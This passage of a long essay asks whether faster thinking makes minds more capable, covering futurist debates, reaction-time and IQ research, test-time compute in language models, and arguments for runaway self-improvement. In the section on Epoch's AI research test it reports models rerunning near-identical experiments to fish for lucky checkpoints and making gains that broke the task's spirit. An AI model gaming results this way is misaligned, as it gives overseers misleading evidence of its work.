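Kelly's delays come from cells and colliders, but people also cause delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will hold the transformation back more than any lack of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and More had told the Extropians something similar in 1998.

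Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause the delay, but they don't think the analysis should end there. They want to know whether trials could be faster and more efficient, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

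By Amdahl's law, faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test. With infinitely fast thought, it would reach patients in eight years instead of ten. If thought stayed at its current speed but regulators found a safe way to halve the trials, the drug would arrive in six years. Doing both would cut the time to four. These figures are invented but not unreasonable, and with them, halving the trials saves more time than any increase in the speed of thought.

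This argument applies more to what fast minds can do for us than to their dealings with one another, which don't have to wait for human decisions.

### When everything speeds up together

Hutter took this idea to its limit with his virtual society, whose computers keep getting faster. If the members' minds and surroundings sped up by the same factor, they would not notice any change. If they could see the outside world, the people there would look slower to them but no less intelligent. If the computers sped up fast enough, the members would experience an infinite amount of subjective time in a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would appear to them to stop.

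Hutter thought the faster society might look less intelligent to outsiders as it advanced, once they had fallen too far behind to follow it. A society with a great deal to store and send would have good reason to compress its messages, and a perfectly compressed message is indistinguishable from random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. The insiders could still slow down enough to talk to outsiders, if they had the patience. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that change was also faster on the inside when foragers lived outside farming societies or farmers lived outside industrial cities.

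In Hutter's account, speed is always relative. If someone's slow colleagues sped up, she would get more done, and to her the change would feel the same as if she had slowed down. By the same reasoning, if a mind alone became a million times faster, its colleagues, instruments and laboratory animals would all seem to slow down a millionfold. It would have more time to think between events, but would learn less about the world in each subjective year.

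If a whole society speeds up, its members have colleagues who keep pace, and they can do a thousand years of mathematics, philosophy or novel-writing in under nine hours of our time. They can experiment on their virtual surroundings just as quickly, but they can learn from those experiments only what follows from the program that runs the surroundings. Hutter remarks that members who knew the program would not need to search for their laws of physics. To find out why our cells age, they would need someone outside to grow cells for them.

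## Among people, are faster thinkers more intelligent?

Futurists argued about speed mostly using imaginary minds, such as uploads, poodles and prisoners. Psychologists have studied real people, who differ a little in how fast they think, to see whether faster thinkers also do better on intelligence tests. Francis Galton looked for such a connection in the late nineteenth century and found none. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, attribute this result to imprecise measurements and a lack of suitable statistics.

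Later researchers timed people on tasks so easy that almost nobody gets them wrong. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, used a box with a small screen and a row of buttons. For simple reaction time, participants rested a finger on one button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. For four-choice reaction time, they rested two fingers of each hand on four numbered buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. Thirty-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple task and 539 on the four-choice task.

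Quick fingers help with both, so some psychologists prefer to measure inspection time, which *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?* describes. The participant briefly sees two vertical lines joined at the top, then takes as long as she likes to say which was longer. Her inspection time is how long she needs to see the lines to answer correctly in, say, nine trials out of ten.

These researchers use "intelligence" to mean performance on mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as pattern puzzles. The general factor of intelligence, or *g*, is a statistical summary of what the scores have in common across many people. It does not by itself identify anything in the brain.

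### How strong is the connection?

In *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies from fifty years of research, with 53,542 participants. They found that quicker people tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and that for some measures the connection gets stronger as the timed task gets more complex. Der and Deary report that the review's correlations range from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight buttons. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with differences in speed, which is 5 per cent for the first figure and 16 per cent for the second. For inspection time, a meta-analysis of 92 studies by Grudnik and Kranzler found an average correlation of −0.30 (9 per cent), which rose in strength to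 −0.51 (26 per cent) after corrections for measurement error and for samples in which people were too alike.

Many of the participants in such studies were students, who are mostly above average in intelligence and vary less than the population does. An article in The Psychologist compared this to studying extraversion by recruiting only party animals. Der and Deary avoided the problem by testing 2,196 people from in and around Glasgow, chosen to represent the population. Four-choice reaction time correlated with test scores at −0.44 among 30-year-olds and −0.53 among 69-year-olds, accounting for 19 and 28 per cent of the variation in scores.

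But their intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so a quick person could score higher just by getting further. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* adjusted statistically for the effect of a time limit and found that the correlation between speed and reasoning fell only from −0.42 to −0.32. Most of the connection therefore does not seem to come from the time limit.

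The connection looks stronger still when speed is measured better. Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023), in *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, report that a single task typically shares up to 10 per cent of its variation with intelligence, but a broad set of tasks shares 20 to 50 per cent, presumably because the peculiarities of each task average out. They also timed the brain directly, using scalp electrodes to record how soon after a signal certain voltage peaks appear. They had found in an earlier study that these timings accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in intelligence, but thought the figure was probably too high and repeated the work with 148 new participants. This time the timings accounted for 24 to 61 per cent of the variation (correlations of −0.49 to −0.78), depending on how they analysed the recordings.

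### Why quickness might help on an untimed test

It is not obvious why being a fraction of a second quicker should help with a puzzle that takes minutes. The usual explanation in the 1970s, according to *Binet's Error*, compared people to computers running the same program at different speeds. This is almost exactly the idea of weak superintelligence, applied to the small differences between ordinary people. But a faster computer should only reach the same answer sooner.

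The psychologist Arthur Jensen offered a better explanation in *Clocking the Mind* (2006). He argued that a person can attend to only a little information at once, and that this information fades quickly unless she stores it, which takes time. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head might first work out that 30 times 47 is 1,410, then have to remember this while she works out that 6 times 47 is 282. If the second step takes too long, she forgets the 1,410 and has to start again. Harder problems require her to remember more, until at some point she can't solve them. A quicker person can solve harder problems before reaching that point, even with no time limit.

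Jensen attributed differences in speed to rhythms in the brain. He supposed that nerve cells become more and less ready to respond in regular waves, which are faster in some people than in others. A signal that arrives at a bad moment is delayed until the next wave, and the delay is longer when the waves are slow. People with slow waves would therefore respond quickly on some trials and very slowly on others, and their slowest responses would be the best indicator of their intelligence.

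In *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, Schubert (2019) confirmed that intelligence is more closely related to people's slowest responses than to their fastest. Across 19 studies with 3,767 participants, test scores correlated at −0.33 with the slowest responses and −0.18 with the fastest. But the pattern was no stronger in tests of general intelligence, although Jensen's followers would expect it to be, and it was weaker in less intelligent samples. Jensen also held that a person's average reaction time and its variability from trial to trial are almost perfectly correlated, and that variability is the more basic of the two. Der and Deary found correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.6, and variability had little connection with intelligence after they controlled for the average. Some of this may be measurement error, since twenty or forty trials give only a rough estimate of a person's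 variability.

### Faster at what?

Schubert and Frischkorn reviewed studies that separate the stages of a task and found that more intelligent people are faster only in the middle stages, when they evaluate a signal, update their memory and choose a response. They take just as long as other people to register the signal and to move a finger. If they simply had faster brains, they should be faster at every stage.

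Much of the evidence about this middle part comes from a mathematical model in which a person collects noisy information for each answer until she has enough to decide. The drift rate is the average rate at which this information moves her towards the right answer. Schubert and Frischkorn cite correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence, far higher than those for reaction time. They describe drift rate as a speed.

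Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, argue that this description is mistaken, although Weigard had used it too. They fitted a second model, in which evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong one build up separately and race each other. Suppose Ann gathers evidence for the right answer at 3 units a second and for the wrong one at 1, while Ben's rates are 5 and 3. Ben is faster because he gathers more evidence overall. But the right answer's lead grows by 2 units a second for both of them, so Ben is no more efficient than Ann at telling relevant information from irrelevant.

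Weigard and colleagues applied the model to more than 1,000 young adults and 9,000 children, who had to say whether each picture in a series matched an earlier one. Efficiency explained 5 to 21 per cent of the variation in general cognitive ability, depending on the sample and the version of the task. Overall speed explained less than 1 per cent. Drift rate correlated strongly with efficiency and only weakly with speed. These results depend on the racing model being roughly right, and other researchers have suggested that its measure of speed reflects urgency or arousal. But they fit the main rival to Jensen's theory, which Mashburn et al. (2023) describe as the view that intelligence depends on the ability to avoid distraction and stay focused.

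### Faster on nicotine

All of these studies compare people who differ in many ways besides speed. To find out whether speed itself makes the difference, researchers have to change it and see what happens to test scores. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter* by giving people nicotine through the skin.

They described the set-up and gave the figures in a conference abstract the same year. In *Faster equals smarter?*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues report that 47 people took part. Each did the tests once on nicotine and once on a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with the Sternberg task, in which a person sees a short list of items, then a single item, and says whether it was on the list. They also recorded how soon the P3 appeared after the single item. The P3 is a peak of voltage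 that usually comes about 300 milliseconds after a signal.

Nicotine sped people up, shortening both their reaction times and the delay before the P3, but their test scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that some feature of the brain's structure produces both.

The experiment was small for so broad a conclusion. If nicotine had no effect on test scores, a difference as large as the one observed would still turn up about eight times in a hundred, close to the usual cut-off of five. If the drug made people faster by a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ), and a correlation of 0.4 between speed and test scores were entirely due to speed raising scores, then scores should rise by about two IQ points, which a test of 47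 people could easily miss. The experiment therefore counts against a large immediate benefit from speed, but not against a small one.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Smoking and Raven IQ*, had the opposite result. People scored significantly higher on a difficult pattern test in a session with smoking than in one without. But smokers know when they are smoking, and regular smokers may do worse than usual when they cannot smoke, so the placebo experiment is the better evidence.

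Other findings suggest that a boost in speed does little by itself. Training makes people faster at the tasks they practise, but not at others. Schubert and Frischkorn think the common cause may lie in white matter, the bundles of insulated fibres that connect parts of the brain. Thicker and better insulated fibres carry signals faster, and more fibres can carry more signals at once. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics*, published in July 2026, adds to the evidence that white matter is linked to reaction time.

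Speed might still affect intelligence while the brain is growing. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children and adolescents over time, in which better white matter led to faster processing, faster processing to a larger working memory, and a larger working memory to better reasoning. If that is right, years of faster thinking might help to raise intelligence, even though a few hours of it on nicotine do not.

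### Slower on the hard questions

The tasks in most of these studies take about a second. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, looked at problems that take longer. They used data from 1,176 young adults who had done an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. High scorers were faster than others on simple tests of speed, as usual, but they took longer on the puzzles they answered correctly.

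High scorers might have been slower overall because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so they saw more of the hard puzzles, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on one puzzle at a time. High scorers answered the first eight puzzles faster and the other sixteen more slowly. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, because guessing is quick and weaker solvers probably guessed more of their correct answers on hard puzzles.

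Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. When activity in different regions was more synchronized, the simulated decision circuit gathered evidence for longer before deciding and made fewer mistakes. In the models, good solvers were slower because they put off deciding until the parts of the problem had been combined.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the test Finney suggested in 1996, in which an average man would get hard problems and unlimited time. The participants could take as long as they liked, and many still got the hard puzzles wrong. But they chose when to stop, so the result doesn't show that more time wouldn't have helped them.

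### From twice as fast to a thousand times

The differences in speed between people are tiny compared with the speedups the futurists discussed. Among Der and Deary's thirty-year-olds, the standard deviation of four-choice reaction time was 72 milliseconds, so about 95 per cent of them probably took between 395 and 683 milliseconds. The slowest people in that range took less than twice as long as the fastest. A thousandfold speedup would reduce the average to about half a millisecond.

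Extrapolating the correlation of −0.44 to such a mind gives a nearly worthless answer. If each millisecond saved raises test scores by the same amount, someone who reacted instantly would have an IQ of about 150. If each halving of reaction time raises scores by the same amount, a thousandfold speedup would give an IQ of about 440. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart within the range of human reaction times.

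The upload in Vinge's weak superhumanity also differs from quick people in how it is faster. Quick people are quicker at some stages of a task than at others, and their brains may be better connected. The upload keeps its old connections and runs every stage faster by the same factor. It would still do brilliantly on many of the psychologists' tests. It would experience a ten-minute test as lasting nearly a week, and two lines flashed for a twentieth of a second would seem to stay in view for fifty seconds, if its eyes were fast enough. Neither result would mean that it could solve a problem it could not have solved before the speedup with enough time. Tests that last a few minutes also do not measure what a person might learn in a thousand years.

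Jensen's theory is the strongest argument that speed produces intelligence, but under it this upload would have no advantage on an untimed test. Jensen argues that quick people do better because they finish a step before the results of earlier steps fade. If everything in the mind runs a thousand times faster, those results also fade a thousand times sooner, and the upload forgets the 1,410 at the same point in the multiplication as before. It would benefit only if its processing sped up while its memories faded at the old rate, which would change how the mind works as well as its speed.

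## Do AI systems become more capable when they think for longer?

Nobody can run a human mind a thousand times faster to see what it becomes, but engineers do something similar with AI systems every day. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training and then normally leave unchanged. Researchers can therefore keep the weights the same and change only how fast the model runs or how long it thinks.

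The futurists usually treated speed as one thing, but for a language model it can mean three different things. The model can do the same computation faster, which gives the same answer sooner. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Or it can try the problem many times in parallel, and someone picks the best attempt.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6* that the company said the model would run on Cerebras chips at 750 tokens a second. That is roughly 560 English words a second, more than two hundred times the pace of speech. The model also had a setting called Max, which made it think for longer, and one called Ultra, which let it start sub-agents to share the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran 2.5 times faster for customers who paid double, and Mowshowitz called this a remarkably good deal in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

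The faster Fable that customers can pay for is weak superintelligence in Vinge's sense, except that the mind being sped up isn't human. It has the same weights as the slower version, so it does better only when time is limited. It can write 2.5 times as much reasoning in an hour, and the value of that speed depends on how much the extra reasoning improves its answers.

### Longer chains

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation. This limits how many steps in a row it can take before it has to write something, however hard the problem is. Writing down intermediate results gets around the limit because the model can use them in later steps, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

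Some problems may be solvable only by thinking for longer. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that many important problems, including parts of mathematics and the simulation of physical systems, consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about science, but it can be made precise for a neural network because we can count the sequential steps the network performs.

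But a longer chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000. Models do check their work and correct errors, so real chains are correct more often than this. Still, a mind that seldom notices its own mistakes will gain little from extra time.

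On some tasks, models even do worse the longer they reason. Gema and colleagues (2025) built such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One type asked how many fruits a person has if they hold an apple and an orange, but added an irrelevant probability about the variety. With more reasoning, Claude models paid more attention to the irrelevant part. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction but tended to treat the question as a familiar puzzle that it only resembled. Both failures fit Burkhead's description of a thinker who misses the point a hundred times faster. The study tested 2025 models, and newer ones may well answer these questions correctly.

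At the top of the current range, extra thinking makes AI systems slightly more capable. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the tester Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its general index at the highest thinking setting and 62, level with its main rivals, at the next setting down.

### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

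1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after a hundred attempts and 95 per cent after three hundred. If each attempt has a one in a million chance, it takes about three million attempts to reach 95 per cent, and if the chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A test can often do this in programming, and a proof checker can do it in mathematics. Otherwise, one can take a vote among the attempts, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. Ashby's amplifier also needed a way to select the right answer.

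Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a mid-sized model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model either reasoned for between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens or made many attempts of a fixed length and voted on the answer. Longer reasoning gained more accuracy per token, but because the attempts ran in parallel, voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. On problems like these, running many copies of a model can substitute for having one copy think longer.

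Sub-agents divide the work, so they are closer to a firm than to a vote. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work when it ran alone and 91.9 with sub-agents. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0. On this test, adding sub-agents raised the score more than replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol did.

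### A small model against a large one

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, directly compared more thinking with a better mind. They gave a small model extra computing while it worked on mathematics problems and compared it with a model 14 times larger, keeping the total computing equal. The small model could use the extra computing to search among possible steps, with a second model scoring each one, or to revise its own answers.

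On problems that the small model already solved some of the time, extra thinking could take it past the large one. On the hardest problems, which it almost never solved, extra thinking helped very little, and the computing was better spent on a larger model. Snell and colleagues also found that the best method of thinking varied with difficulty. Choosing the method to suit each problem made the extra computing more than four times as efficient as taking the best of many attempts.

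These results are a quantitative version of the dog argument. Extra thinking time could make up for a fourteenfold difference in size if the small model already had some ability to solve the problem, but it helped very little otherwise. The experiment can't show that the hardest problems were permanently out of reach, because the small model's thinking time was limited. It does suggest that a mind is best judged against a particular problem, since the same mind can be "merely slow" at one problem and hopeless at another.

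### New abilities or better aim?

Soon afterwards, developers began training models to reason at length. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, credited such methods with much of that year's progress, which had come largely without bigger training runs. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent in ten months.

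Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning had given models new abilities. They compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts got it right. The trained models did better when *k* was 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* was large.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training raises A to 95 per cent but lowers B to zero, because the model no longer uses the unusual approach that B needs. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 0.95 problems on average and the base model 0.52. With 200 attempts at each, the base model solves both nearly every time, while the trained model still solves only A.

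Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, so training had made that reasoning more likely without adding new kinds. But a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write every proof, and so would Ashby's cubic centimetre of air. Saying that the reasoning was already there is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is small enough for somebody to make and check them.

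They found that distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new patterns of reasoning by training it on the worked solutions of a stronger one. Reinforcement learning may also achieve more than their experiments showed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model when the training follows a curriculum, which usually means easier problems before harder ones. That makes sense, because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from, and learning to solve easier ones first can help it begin to succeed.

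Whatever the mix of new abilities and better use of existing ones, models have improved by far more than longer thinking would explain. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest tier. Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored under 10 per cent. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the tests, set every model to its maximum effort, so a lower effort setting did not limit the older model.

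### What a large budget buys

Mathematics problems with known answers are a narrow test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI report from October 2026, describes a broader one, in which a model had to discover something. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. It compared their results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

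On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training. After allowing for that and leaving out gains that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's figure at 2 per cent, which the summary treats as no improvement.

When they got stuck, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good-looking result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). This amounts to making many attempts without a reliable way to judge them. If the score depends partly on luck, picking the best of a hundred runs selects the luckiest, and a larger budget just makes the misleading result more convincing.

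Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result, as did a model that was given the text. They could not fully carry out what the paper explained, whereas Egan hopefully pictured patient minds that could master any discovery once somebody explained it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar findings from two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering themselves, but the scientists who had written the papers rejected the results.

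METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to find out when spending more on an AI agent stops being worthwhile. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 of labour on each 1 per cent of improvement. AI agents could spend up to $10,000 a run, which would buy 4 per cent at the human rate. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, managed about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The agents were better value than people for small sums but worse for large ones. More time helped them less than it helped human researchers, who themselves spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

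A different METR experiment shows how a better mind can look like a faster one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so METR reported a speedup of 1.8. This was not a speedup in the sense Drexler meant. Fable 5's advantage in quality could be measured as time saved only because people using the weaker model could also do the task.

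### Tasks a day long

METR is best known for its time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

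These hours measure how long people take, and the model may finish much sooner. So a longer horizon doesn't mean that the same model thought for longer. Most of the growth came with new models, which were more reliable and could also use more time. The chain of steps from earlier shows how reliability affects the length of task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do tasks ten times as long, even if it has no thoughts that the old model couldn't have had.

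The long time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design tests of AI that its own staff might use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are getting better at this kind of work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline at designing tests, while a year earlier every model was clearly below the standard. He adds that METR had few such tasks and had estimated most of the human completion times.

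Ordinary work seems closer to the judgment tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart leads people to expect far more than models deliver on real research. He estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas extrapolations from the chart gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on a first attempt and failed to identify when a second was needed, although they were fast enough to make one.

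This pattern fits the difficulty Bostrom saw with his genie-accelerated human, whose speed was of little use without a good criterion. When a program can check which answers are right, models get better results by thinking longer, and training on those results improves the models. Both processes slow down when nobody can write such a program.

### Proofs nobody had found

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than search faster through human ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had worked on since 2002. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, one of those specialists, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. Proofs in this field often depend on an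 object with just the right properties, which somebody has to think of before anyone can check it.

Experts described a smaller achievement differently. In January 2026 an AI system wrote a program for graphics processors that beat the best human version by more than 15 per cent. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the engineers who had set the task, who said the system's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". One would expect this of a fast and careful human mind, but not, or at least not so obviously, what Moshkovitz describes.

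But a new idea doesn't have to come from a new kind of mind. If a hundred specialists had each given the conjecture the equivalent of five full years, they would have spent 500 years on it in all. Ten thousand copies of a model, each thinking ten times faster than a person, would match that total in less than two days. Mathematics is also the field best suited to making many attempts, because a proof checker can confirm when one has succeeded. The proof shows that the system found what people had missed, but not whether people would have found it with more time.

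Whether people can follow the result is a separate question, and it bears on Aaronson's old conjecture that a human could understand any AI if it were slowed down enough. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 23 years to finish it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in a little over five weeks.

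So most of the length came from how Claude first wrote the proof, not from anything in the theorem that people can't grasp. But the computer that checks the proof follows rules without understanding, like Searle's man with the rulebook, and a mathematician who only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones doesn't understand it much better. To understand the proof, she has to see why it goes the way it does, which usually means finding a few ideas that organize the rest.

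Moshkovitz evidently understood enough of the other proof to say what was new in it. In this case, the gap lies between what people can invent and what they can comprehend, which is where Yudkowsky drew his line in 1996. The case gives some support to Egan's threshold. A proof that stayed millions of lines long, however hard people and machines tried to shorten it, would count against Egan, at least for human readers with ordinary lifetimes.

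Lean also makes it possible to measure the gap between AI systems. Somebody could have a model from early 2025 attempt the Unique Games Conjecture repeatedly, without access to the proof, while Lean checked each attempt. If the model found a proof after a million attempts, the newer system's lead would amount to a factor of a million in time. If it found nothing after a trillion, its defenders could still ask for more attempts, but that would take the kind of patience that Aaronson's *k* of 10²⁰ requires.

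## Would faster or smarter minds set off a runaway?

A mind much faster or better than ours would matter far more if it could build a successor as far above itself as it was above us, and do so in less time. Good had argued in 1965 that machines would do this, and in November 1996 Yudkowsky told the Extropians much the same. He wrote that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, so "everything goes to infinity". Hanson objected that this depends on how hard it is to get smarter. The difficulty might rise so quickly that each generation would take longer to improve on itself than the last, and people knew far too little to rule that out. Yudkowsky answered by switching from intelligence to speed. He wrote that outrunning a task takes no extra smartness, however quickly its difficulty grows, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

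### Two years, one year, six months

Two days later, in a post called *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the web essay that sets out this argument, *Staring into the Singularity*. He was still revising it in May 2001, the date of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. The blogger Laurel Papworth quoted its opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). It goes through three versions of Moore's law:

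1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. It doubles every two years of work.
3. It doubles every two subjective years of work.

Suppose that computers as able as human researchers take over the design of computers. They need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them another two years of subjective time, but they now live through two years in one. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth takes three. The times add up to

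2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Twenty doublings would make the computers about a million times faster, and the twentieth would finish two minutes before the four years were up. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published an argument of this kind in 1985.

The opening that Papworth quoted gives 2021 as the date. It reminded Papworth of a joke forecast about Elvis impersonators, whose number had supposedly risen from 170 to 85,000 and would at that rate reach a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who only extends a curve. Yudkowsky also argued that the curve would steepen because the researchers themselves would speed up.

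That reason depends on the third version of the law, which rests on the assumptions that the work is all thinking, so nobody has to wait for a chip factory, and that every doubling takes as much thinking as the one before. Hanson had already questioned the second assumption about intelligence. Yudkowsky had therefore only moved the question from minds to computers, where thirty years of regular doublings made constant difficulty seem natural.

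### Hanson looks at the history of computing

In the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he wasn't sure whose thinking was supposed to set the pace, so he considered two possibilities. If all of humanity's thinking counts, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. However, the population grew for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counts, the doubling time should have fallen as their numbers rose. Hanson believed it had not, and asked whether anybody had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

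Both tests are based on the number of people, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about speed. Doubling the number of engineers doesn't always achieve as much as doubling their thinking speed, because some steps have to wait for others. Still, the number of engineers had grown a great deal while the doubling time stayed roughly the same. The most likely explanation is that each doubling had been harder than the last.

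Eleven days earlier, Hanson had argued more broadly that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. Computers, he added, had sped up enormously over the past century without much effect on the rate of economic growth. Finney replied that computers might still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson answered that even if they came to do most of it, and kept improving at the usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

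Damien Sullivan pointed out that the loop was already running. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and he doubted that they could design current chips in two years without the previous ones. The result had been steady exponential growth. He expected computers to supply the ideas as well in the next step, but he saw no reason that this would make the growth explosive.

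Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day, saying he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback. He said it was not plausible as a forecast, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, gains in intelligence. This was a retreat from his position in 1996, when he had used recursive Moore's law to dismiss Hanson's objection outright. He still held that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up", and that anyone who studied it would confirm this. But positive feedback alone does not produce a runaway. For example, a savings account earns interest on its interest but still grows at a constant 5 per cent a year.

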